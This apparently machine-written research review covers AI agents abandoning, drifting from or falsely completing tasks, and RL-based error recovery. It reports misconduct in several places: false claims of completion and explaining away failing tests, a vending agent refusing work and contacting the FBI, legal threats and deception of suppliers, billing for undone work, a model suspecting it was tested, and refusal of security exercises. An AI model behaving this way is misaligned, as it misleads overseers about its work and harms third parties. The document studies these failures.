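An agent can also make an error by leaving something out, which leaves no wrong result to notice. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASIWorld*, observed this in a survival game where agents gather food, make equipment, build shelters and explore dungeons. Fourteen models each controlled one character in the same world for seven hours. All used Claude Code as their harness and could act directly or write programs to control their character. The world kept changing as they played, and what they built or used up stayed that way.

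Most agents eventually recovered when the game reported a problem. Every agent that ran out of food found more, and every builder that chose an invalid site later found a valid one. All but one of the agents that lacked materials or lost a fight later made an item or won another fight.

Some agents needed many attempts, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid building sites before it succeeded. Lin and colleagues count this as a recovery because they ask only whether the agent eventually succeeded, and seven hours allow a lot of trial and error. Under Kraishan's limit of 15 tool calls per trial, the same behaviour would have been a failure.

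Agents did worse when the game gave no signal. Five built all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions. The last step was to fit a door lock, which needed only two pieces of wood and one stone, and its instructions were on the same page as the shelter's. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities as soon as the game's counter showed 37 out of 37. Agents also prepared incompletely for the dungeons, and 12 of the 14 filled at most two of their five equipment slots.

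Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused on the shelter but made the job look finished too early. That is plausible, but the agents chose their own goals, so the two that left out the lock may have decided they didn't need one. The harness also compressed their contexts during the game, which could have removed the instructions. Each model played only once, and two omissions among five builders are too few to show that either model is prone to leaving out the lock. Lin and colleagues could test their explanation by having the game count the lock as a 38th piece.

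## Why do agents abandon tasks, drift off them or declare them done too early?

The leading agents of 2026 seldom give up openly. When they fail, they usually either report that the work is finished or run out of turns while still trying. The best-supported explanation for the false reports is that agents often test their work in ways that can't reveal what is missing. Long unattended runs used to break down after a small misunderstanding, but in simulations the best models no longer seem to have this problem.

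### Giving up, drifting and false completion

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email and told a helper agent to stock the machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered while it was still on its way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The harness kept prompting it to continue its task, and it kept refusing, although it still had $476.

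The same model drifted off task in another run. Sales were poor because the agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location. It looked up permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings about other locations instead of fixing the machine it had.

False completion is harder for a user to spot than an admission of giving up, because the agent reports the whole task as done. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional engineering software. In one run, the agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board it was working from, then reported that the design met every requirement.

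### How failed runs end

Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 tasks, such as modelling a machine part or laying out a circuit board. An agent could end its run by declaring the task done or failed. Otherwise the run continued to a turn limit, usually 100 turns for agents that typed commands and 200 for those that used a mouse and keyboard. Code then checked the agent's files against the requirements. Of the 2,142 runs, 1,506 scored zero, not counting seven with a scoring problem.

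| Model | Failed runs | Declared done | Reached turn limit | Declared failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 186 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 167 | 74% | 19% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 230 | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 224 | 40% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 224 | 39% | 58% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 254 | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 221 | 25% | 62% | under 1% |
| All | 1,506 | 47% | 47% | 3% |

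In most of the remaining failures, the agent ran past a five-hour time limit. How agents failed also depended on the interface. Agents that typed commands declared the task done in 61% of their failures and reached the turn limit in 36%. Agents that used a mouse and keyboard declared it done in only 37% and reached the turn limit in 55%, since dozens of clicks may be needed for work that a short script can do.

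GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest score, yet it wrongly declared the task done in 162 of its 306 runs, more often than any other model. This is partly because weaker models ran out of turns before they had anything to submit. Still, a declaration from any of these agents was poor evidence of success. Only 629 runs scored above zero, so even if all of them ended with a declaration, they would account for just under half of all declarations.

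In *DevicesWorld*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among failures on tasks spread over phones, computers and a simulated smart home. For example, an agent might have to read a code on one phone, find a contact on another and fill in a form on a computer. Agents had 50 steps, and the best agent completed 12.5% of the tasks. Overall, agents declared the task done in 58.3% of failed runs and ran out of steps or time in the other 41.7%.

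| Agent | Declared done | Ran out of steps or time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% |
| UFO³ (with GPT-5.5) | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 38% | 62% |

UFO³ is a harness that splits a task among separate agents for the devices. It used the same model as the agent in the first row and solved about as many tasks, but its failed runs were much more likely to have run out of steps or time. How a failed run ends therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Splitting the work also created a new way to stop early. An agent for one device could report that it had not produced a result but still mark its part as finished, and the agent in charge would then count it as complete.

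When agents wrongly declared success, the result most often had the wrong contents (45% of cases). Agents often confirmed that a file existed or that a command had succeeded without looking inside the file. In another 26% of cases, they had worked on every device but left requirements unmet on at least two.

Agents that ran out of steps or time were mostly stuck, so more steps would probably have helped few of them. In 45% of these runs, they never found the information they needed, often because they kept searching the same app. In 35%, they could not complete the final operation, such as saving a note, and in the rest they failed to recover from an explicit error.

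### What unfinished work looks like

In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined what agents had left undone in command-line tasks. Three of the researchers each read 20 failed runs and used their findings to write instructions for a language-model agent, which labelled all the failed runs.

| Type of failure | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
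| Partial implementation | 42.2% | The agent's own tests pass, but it has skipped part of the instructions |
| Over-trust in quick tests | 29.5% | The agent tries a few easy cases and misses the unusual ones |
| Premature termination | 12.9% | The agent writes the code and stops without any check |
| Invented commands or options | 7.0% | The agent keeps calling something that does not exist |
| Fixation | 5.1% | The agent repeats one command at least ten times with small edits |
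| Explaining away errors | 3.3% | The agent sees tests fail, calls the failures old or unreliable, and finishes |

Fan and colleagues do not name the model that failed in these ways. It was probably MiniMax M2.7, which produced the 10,680 runs they collected for training, but it could be one of the Qwen3 models they trained on those runs.

In the typical cases of the two largest groups, which make up 72% of the failures, the agent tested its work but tested the wrong things. This agrees with the verification failures that Hua and colleagues found in the leading models of early 2026, and it suggests that simply reminding agents to run tests would prevent only a minority of these failures.

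### Giving up in models of 2024 and early 2025

Older models explicitly gave up more often than newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 runs by nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. The models came from two developers, which the institute calls A and B. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 security exercises, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

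Agents could not end these runs by quitting. If a model replied without calling a tool, the harness prompted it to continue, and the run ended only when the agent succeeded, exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Three models (A1, B2 and B3) still gave up on some tasks after trying for a while. They stopped calling tools and instead sent messages that claimed the task was impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress. One message from A1 opened with "My dearest friend" and explained at length why the obstacle seemed insurmountable.

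The institute measured this by having GPT-4.1 read the messages from ten failed runs of each model. In B1, B2 and B3, between 20% and 60% of messages said that the task was unsolvable as given, asked for more information or told the user what to do. The newest model from each developer, A4 and B5, almost never wrote such messages. The evidence for B5 is weaker because more than three-quarters of the messages it wrote alongside its tool calls were empty.

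The models had other faults too. A4 switched back and forth between approaches, B1 became repetitive, and B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent. B4 refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts, usually by entering an apology in the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It refused because the tasks involved security work, not because they were difficult, but scores alone don't distinguish this from giving up.

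The results are for models that are now at least 18 months old. METR's count of o1's failures, in which premature abandonment was the most common cause, is from the same period.

### Drift in long unattended runs

Running a simulated vending machine involves no hard steps, but in early tests every model, on average, stopped selling before the simulation ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run sold nothing.

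The breakdowns usually started with a small mistake: on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had already arrived. They often came later in the day, so the helper agent reported an error when told to stock them. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but agents invented elaborate explanations based on the false belief and acted on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, the last of which gave the supplier one second to pay.

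A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared early on that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it worked out from the date on an email that the goods had arrived, and it began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context explained the breakdowns. The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. If losing older text caused the breakdowns, models whose context filled up sooner should also have stopped selling sooner. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled up. A comparison of nine averages is weak evidence, but GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of its history, so the loss of older text is unlikely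 to be the main cause.

These breakdowns have largely disappeared from the best models. Andon Labs' follow-up benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The company reports that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. In early 2026, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quoted Andon Labs as saying that the best models no longer struggled with long-term coherence.

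The scores support this. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, give or take $1,074. If one run had ended with no money, that margin would have more than tripled. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, and the main complaint about all three models was that they deceived suppliers.

Newer models still behave oddly in some runs, but in a different way. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth because it suspected throughout the year, correctly, that it was being tested. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, but it stayed on the task.

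Results from real businesses are less encouraging. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Almost all chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours straight. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to billing strangers for work it had not done.

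In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five businesses each, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, after spending only $65 per business on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost more. A business that spent nothing would have ranked above all 15, so Astra's inactivity may not mean it gave up. Three days is also short for a new business, so these results can't show whether the agents would have persisted.

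### Why agents stop too soon

Training may teach agents to submit whatever they have. Suppose that a training task gives a reward of 1 for correct work, 0 for admitting failure and $-c$ for submitting wrong work. An agent whose work has a probability $p$ of being correct does better on average by submitting it if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If there is no penalty for wrong work ($c = 0$), the agent should submit whenever it has any chance of success. If the penalty equals the reward for correct work ($c = 1$), it should submit only when its work is more likely right than wrong.

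The EngiWorld results fit the first case. Agents declared failure in only 48 of 1,506 failed runs, and 31 of those came from one small model. But Gao and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so they can't show that rewards caused the pattern. Such rewards also don't explain why agents skip useful checks. A check that finds a mistake raises $p$, so a reward for correct final work should encourage checking, unless training also penalises long runs.

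Faulty tests in training could also teach agents to declare tasks done too early. Fan and colleagues automatically generated 3,721 practice tasks and rejected 137 working ones for poor quality. In 77% of the failed quality checks, the tests did not match the instructions. They either required something the instructions never mentioned or failed to check something the instructions required. A model trained on tests that miss a requirement would earn full reward for partial work, so Fan and colleagues excluded the rejected tasks from reinforcement learning. It is unknown how often other developers train on such tasks.

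An agent's own tests can also miss its mistakes. If it misreads an instruction or forgets a clause, the tests it writes will probably contain the same mistake and pass. Giving agents another way to look at their work may not be enough to fix this. Gao and colleagues let three command-line agents view images of their own designs on 60 tasks that came without a reference drawing. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 33.3 to 36.6, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 48.1 to 41.5 and Kimi K3's from 31.5 to 26.5. These differences amount to only a few tasks per model, so the safest conclusion is that viewing the images did not reliably help. An image can show that a hole exists but not that its depth is exact, and it can prompt needless changes.

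Some agents may also hurry because they expect to run out of context. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged its context to be nearly full, even when plenty of space remained. Cognition reduced the problem by giving the model a much larger context but using only part of it. The report covers only one model and gives no counts.

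A budget that is really running out can't explain most false completions. On EngiWorld's command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 28 turns, and the limit was at least 100. In DevicesWorld, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 of 50 steps, and the average would be about 14 without the runs that reached the limit.

Another proposed cause is a preference for reasoning over action. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, scored 4,018 runs on software problems for signs that the agent relied on its own reasoning when it should have consulted the computer. The signs were planning at length without acting, issuing several actions without waiting for results, and ending the task based on a predicted outcome without checking it. Runs with higher scores succeeded less often, and reasoning models scored higher than others. Choosing the lowest-scoring run from several attempts improved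 performance by almost 30%.

This shows that the score helps identify bad runs, but long reasoning may be a symptom of a hard problem. Later results also don't support a simple link between more reasoning and early stopping. In EngiWorld, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote almost ten times as much text per turn as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it declared the task done in a much smaller share of its failures and more often ran out of turns or time. On command-line tasks, where running out of turns was less of a problem, the two models scored nearly the same.

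### When stopping is correct

An agent should stop if an unrecoverable error makes the task impossible. Stopping may also be right when the task is possible but beyond the agent's ability. In most types of EngiWorld task, failed runs used 1.7 to 4 times as many turns as successful ones, so an agent that recognised early that it could not succeed would save many of those turns.

A task can be solvable even if agents repeatedly fail it. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 EngiWorld tasks, although experts had built a reference solution for each. Tencent's model Hy3 Preview failed all three attempts at 1,352 of Fan and colleagues' 3,560 usable tasks, each of which had a solution that passed the tests. Stopping after many failed attempts may be a sensible decision about cost, but the agent shouldn't tell the user that the task can't be done.

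To measure whether agents stop at the right time, a benchmark needs tasks that are known to be solvable and tasks that are known to be impossible. A working reference solution shows that a task is solvable. Designers can create an impossible task by removing something that a solvable one requires. DevicesWorld includes some requests that can't be met, and the agent passes by reporting this. EngiWorld gives agents a way to declare failure, but an honest declaration and a false claim of success both score zero.

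Scoring solvable and impossible tasks separately prevents an agent from doing well by always stopping or never stopping. Suppose a benchmark has 80 solvable tasks and 20 impossible ones. An agent that always reports failure gets 20% overall, more than any agent achieved on DevicesWorld, but its scores of 0% on the solvable tasks and 100% on the impossible ones show that it always gives up. Checking the agent's reason for stopping would also help, since an agent that blames a network fault when the real problem is a missing file has stopped at the right time only by luck.

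## Did reinforcement learning improve recovery from errors?

Reinforcement learning improved error recovery in small models. In the most direct test so far, it made a four-billion-parameter model choose better actions after an error and complete more tasks. The model did not choose better actions in ordinary situations, and its advantage disappeared when it had few turns. The evidence for larger models is less direct. Reasoning models usually recover from mistakes that researchers insert into their written reasoning, but they are more prone than other models to repeating their own sentences endlessly.

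### Self-correction before reasoning models

In 2023, language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The models could not identify their wrong answers, so they changed correct ones too.

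Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense test. With the key, the model revises only wrong answers, so even a random second guess would raise its score on a multiple-choice test.

Self-correction also gives a model extra attempts. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers, and it scored 83.0% on the maths problems after nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

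*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own mistakes, but found that rewarding a correct second answer was not enough. A model can earn that reward either by correcting its mistakes or by improving its first answer and then keeping it, and in training it learned to keep its answers unchanged.

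Their method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. The second trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second one:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The model gains reward when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and loses reward when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems.

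| Share of problems | Maths, before | Maths, after | Programming, before | Programming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second answer correct | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

After training, the accuracy of second answers to the maths problems rose by 23.0 percentage points. Better first answers account for 7.4 points, changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones for 14.4, and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%, but it had fewer of them to correct. In programming, first answers did not improve, and most of the gain came from repairing more faulty programs.

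### Fewer errors, better recovery or more attempts

A model that completes more tasks after training may make fewer errors or recover from more of them. It may also make more attempts by using more turns or longer reasoning. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations, as the earlier table of repair rates showed.

A better experiment puts the model from before training and the model from after it in the same state, just after the same error, and gives both the same number of turns. The trained model then can't do better by avoiding the error or by trying for longer. It may still be better at the task in general, so the experimenter also has to start both models from the same state without the error. The share of its normal success that a model keeps after an error is

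$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{error}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $S_{\text{error}}$ and $S_{\text{clean}}$ are the success rates from the state with and without the error. If $\rho$ rises with training, recovery has improved.

Most of the evidence for better recovery does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. METR compared counts of failure causes for different models in different harnesses, and the reasoning models that did well in the Wikipedia game differed from the other models in more than their training.

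Kumar and colleagues gave the programming model the same faulty programs, written by PaLM 2, before and after reinforcement learning with SCoRe. The share it repaired rose from 47.3% to 60.6%, and neither fewer errors nor extra attempts can explain the rise. However, they also trained a version of the model to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers, without reinforcement learning. This version repaired 59.8% of PaLM 2's programs, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own answers, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2 points. A test that uses another model's errors can therefore overstate how well a model corrects its own.

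### One model before and after training

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full experiment, and they tested agents. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multi-turn tasks. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program and can revise it after seeing the test results, for up to 10 turns. In FrozenLake, it has up to 70 turns to cross a grid.

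Their main training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task 16 times and compares the results. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, every action in that attempt gets the same weight:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Training makes actions with a positive weight more likely and actions with a negative weight less likely.

To compare the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, Zhu and colleagues collected states from the middle of runs, half from the untrained model and half from the trained one. Each version chose a next action 16 times from each state, given the same history. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored an action by the share of tests that the new program passed. In FrozenLake, they scored it by the value of the move assuming perfect play afterwards, which can be calculated exactly.

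They also created states that followed an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting state if it was further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the agent's program and kept the result if it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after an inserted error where it chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
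| Tasks completed after the error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks completed after the error, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The first two rows are good evidence of better recovery. Both versions faced the same errors and each action was a single step, so neither fewer errors nor more turns can explain the difference. Greater general skill can't explain it either, because in ordinary states the trained model's actions were slightly worse on average than the untrained model's.

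After an error, the trained model completed 15.6 percentage points more tasks in DeepCoder-MT and 12.7 more in FrozenLake. But it also completed more tasks from the normal starting point, so part of these gains may not come from better recovery. Isolating the effect on recovery would require completion rates from the same states without the error.

Inserted errors may also be easier to deal with than an agent's own. Zhu and colleagues describe both kinds of inserted error as stand-ins for real ones. A random step in the wrong direction doesn't come from a false belief that the agent still holds, and in DeepCoder-MT the agent can tell from failing tests that the program is faulty. The results therefore provide little evidence about silent errors.

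In a smaller test using real mistakes, Zhu and colleagues cut off 191 runs at a failed tool call in BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. Of these runs, 100 came from the untrained model and 91 from the trained one. Both models then took one more action in each of the 191 runs. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases, still less than half, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support instead of repeating the error.

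GRPO gives every action in a run the same weight, which may explain why recovery improved while ordinary actions did not. If an agent submits a faulty program at turn 2, repairs it at turn 4 and passes all the tests, the weight is positive and training reinforces the faulty program along with the repair. In DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training, while the quality of single actions, measured on a fixed set of 512 states, fell by 0.097.

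Results with another method, GiGPO, support this explanation. GiGPO gives separate credit to individual actions by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. In FrozenLake, where attempts often reach the same state, the trained model chose better actions in ordinary states as well as after errors. In DeepCoder-MT, where this is rare, actions in ordinary states again did not consistently improve.

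The trained model solved more tasks than the untrained model when both had the same number of runs per task, at every number up to 128. In terminal tasks, however, the individual actions it chose were fairly likely under the untrained model too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly made the model better at combining such actions into a complete run.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the models were small. The comparison from identical states used models with only 4 billion parameters, and the largest language model that Zhu and colleagues trained had 8 billion. Leading models are much larger and have had far more training, so the size of the effect in them could be quite different.

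### Fewer turns, worse results

The trained models had an advantage only when they were given enough turns. The table gives the share of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight runs, before and after training with GRPO. InterCode-SQL is a set of database tasks.

| Task | Quarter of the turns: before / after | All turns: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8% / 31.5% | 56.8% / 66.5% |
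| FrozenLake | 34.0% / 31.9% | 58.5% / 78.0% |
| BFCL | 4.8% / 3.8% | 37.8% / 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8% / 27.0% | 40.8% / 49.4% |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse on all four tasks. The limit made some FrozenLake and BFCL problems impossible, but both versions still scored well below the maximum possible under the limit. A single correct program solves a DeepCoder-MT problem, so the limit made none of those impossible, but the trained model still lost 11.3 percentage points.

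A likely reason is that the reward was the same whether the agent solved a task on turn 2 or turn 10. A model trained this way loses no reward by submitting a rough program first and using the tests to find its faults. Part of its higher score when allowed all turns therefore comes from making better use of extra attempts. That is hard to separate from recovery in this task, because the agent repairs a faulty program by submitting another one.

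Relying on later corrections is risky when an action can't be undone. An agent that learned to submit a rough version and fix it afterwards would do well in DeepCoder-MT, but the same habit would work badly for bank transfers.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the turn limit during training, from a tenth of the usual number of turns to the full number. With a quarter of the turns, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 45.5% of DeepCoder-MT tasks, up from 31.5% without this change. With all the turns, it solved 66.8%. The 4-billion-parameter model also chose better actions in ordinary states. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to produce weak early actions.

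### When training makes a model repetitive

Reinforcement learning over many turns can also fail. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on three simple games, and its results often improved and then collapsed. Two of the games were FrozenLake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the third, a choice between two slot machines with different risks, the model reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues named this failure the "Echo Trap". They think training kept strengthening phrases that had earned rewards until the model stopped trying anything else.

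The formula for $A_i$ shows why a model might stay in this state. If all 16 attempts at a task are alike and earn the same reward, each $R_i$ equals the mean, so the reward does not reinforce any attempt more than another.

Wang and colleagues found that a drop in the spread of rewards was an early warning of collapse. In one FrozenLake experiment, the spread dropped sharply at training step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Training on only the half of tasks with the most varied results prevented the collapse on FrozenLake. A larger model, with 3 billion parameters, improved on a simulated shopping site without collapsing.

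The model's written reasoning also shrank. In Sokoban, it fell from 307 tokens per response to 90 after 200 training steps. The reward depended on solving the puzzle, and a version trained without written reasoning solved almost as many puzzles, so reasoning at length added little reward.

The Echo Trap is weaker evidence against better recovery than it may seem, because it is repetition across different tasks, not a loop within one run. Wang and colleagues measured success and variety, but not what the model did after an error. A model that always responds the same way would probably recover badly, since it has nothing else to try. But when Zhu and colleagues trained larger models on FrozenLake, the models' results kept improving, so the collapse is not inevitable.

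Reinforcement learning may also achieve little if the model has no skill to build on. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems in Korean, a language in which they reasoned poorly. After training, each model was shown 100 incorrect solutions from each of two problem sets. In five of the six combinations of model and problem set, the model corrected at most 10% of the solutions, and in the sixth it corrected 29%. The training therefore did not produce reliable self-correction, but without the rates before training, we can't tell how much it changed the correction rate.

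### Mistakes inserted into written reasoning

Large reasoning models recover from most mistakes that researchers insert into their reasoning, and some ordinary models can do this too. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model inserted a mistake, and the original model continued the solution with the mistake appearing as part of its own output. In one problem, the overtime rate was 1.2 times normal pay, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3, which its developer does not present as a reasoning model, pointed out the discrepancy and used the correct rate.

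The study's success rates allow an estimate of $\rho$, the share of normal success that each model kept. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

| Model | School maths, no mistake | School maths, after a mistake | Share kept, school maths | Share kept, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 11% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 13% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 44% | 63% |
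| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 45% | 70% |
| QwQ 32B | 95.2% | 66.4% | 70% | 72% |
| R1 671B | 96.4% | 89.3% | 93% | 98% |

On school maths, QwQ did better than two ordinary models more than twice its size, so size can't explain its lead. On competition maths, it was barely ahead of Llama 3.3. QwQ also lost its lead when all the models continued the same altered solutions, written by another model. It then solved only 24.0% of the school problems, against 46.4% for Llama 3.3 and 87.0% for R1. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ checks itself less when the text is not in its own style.

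They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthened an ability that ordinary models already had. The results fit this conclusion, but they come from comparing different models rather than the same model before and after training. Reasoning models also write more before they answer, so some of their advantage may come from extra attempts.

These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who asked models to review finished answers. Being asked to review an answer suggests that it is wrong, even when it is right. The inserted mistakes were also often easy to spot, since some contradicted the problem. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a model's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

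von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger test on nine reasoning models. They used 600 maths problems that every model had solved, interrupted each model's own correct reasoning at five points and made one of seven changes. These included adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The model then continued eight times from each altered text, and counted as having recovered if at least five of its answers were correct.

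Most models recovered in nearly every case. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the results were similar in science and logic. However, every model had already solved every problem, so the test shows little about recovery on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. After a change, QwQ recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's reasoning, while the smallest model recovered in 67.1% when it continued QwQ's.

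Models often expressed doubt just after a change, with words such as "wait" or "let me check". The share of sentences expressing doubt was normally 15.3%, rose after the change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. They conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover.

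Adding the word "Wait" to logic problems tested more directly whether doubt corrects mistakes. When the reasoning was changed early, the word raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points if the change was unrelated reasoning, but by only about one point if it was a wrong step or a false fact. Models already recovered from most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. Still, the result is weak support for the idea that doubt corrects actual mistakes.

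Eight of the nine models also wrote 9 to 32% more when recovering from a wrong step than in their original reasoning. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the mistake did not cause the extra length.

Reasoning models are also better at locating mistakes in reasoning they are given. In the study's fairest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-30B, the reasoning version found the first mistake in 50.8% of word-sorting problems and the ordinary version in 2.8%, although the two were equal in arithmetic at about 76%. Kraishan, by contrast, found that reasoning models noticed faulty tools slightly less often, but a mistake in a sorted list is easier to see than a silent error.

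These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Several of the nine models learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning of their own, and they also recovered from errors. Reinforcement learning may have produced this behavior in R1, but other models can evidently learn it from examples.

### Models that repeat their own text

A reasoning model can also get stuck before it acts, by repeating itself. Unlike in the loops described in earlier sections, the model makes no tool call, so it receives no new result that might change its course. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 700 problems of types that tend to cause such repetition, including long division and logical paradoxes. It counted repeated digits and repeated statements separately.

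| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (imitation of R1) | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.9% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, without reasoning | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

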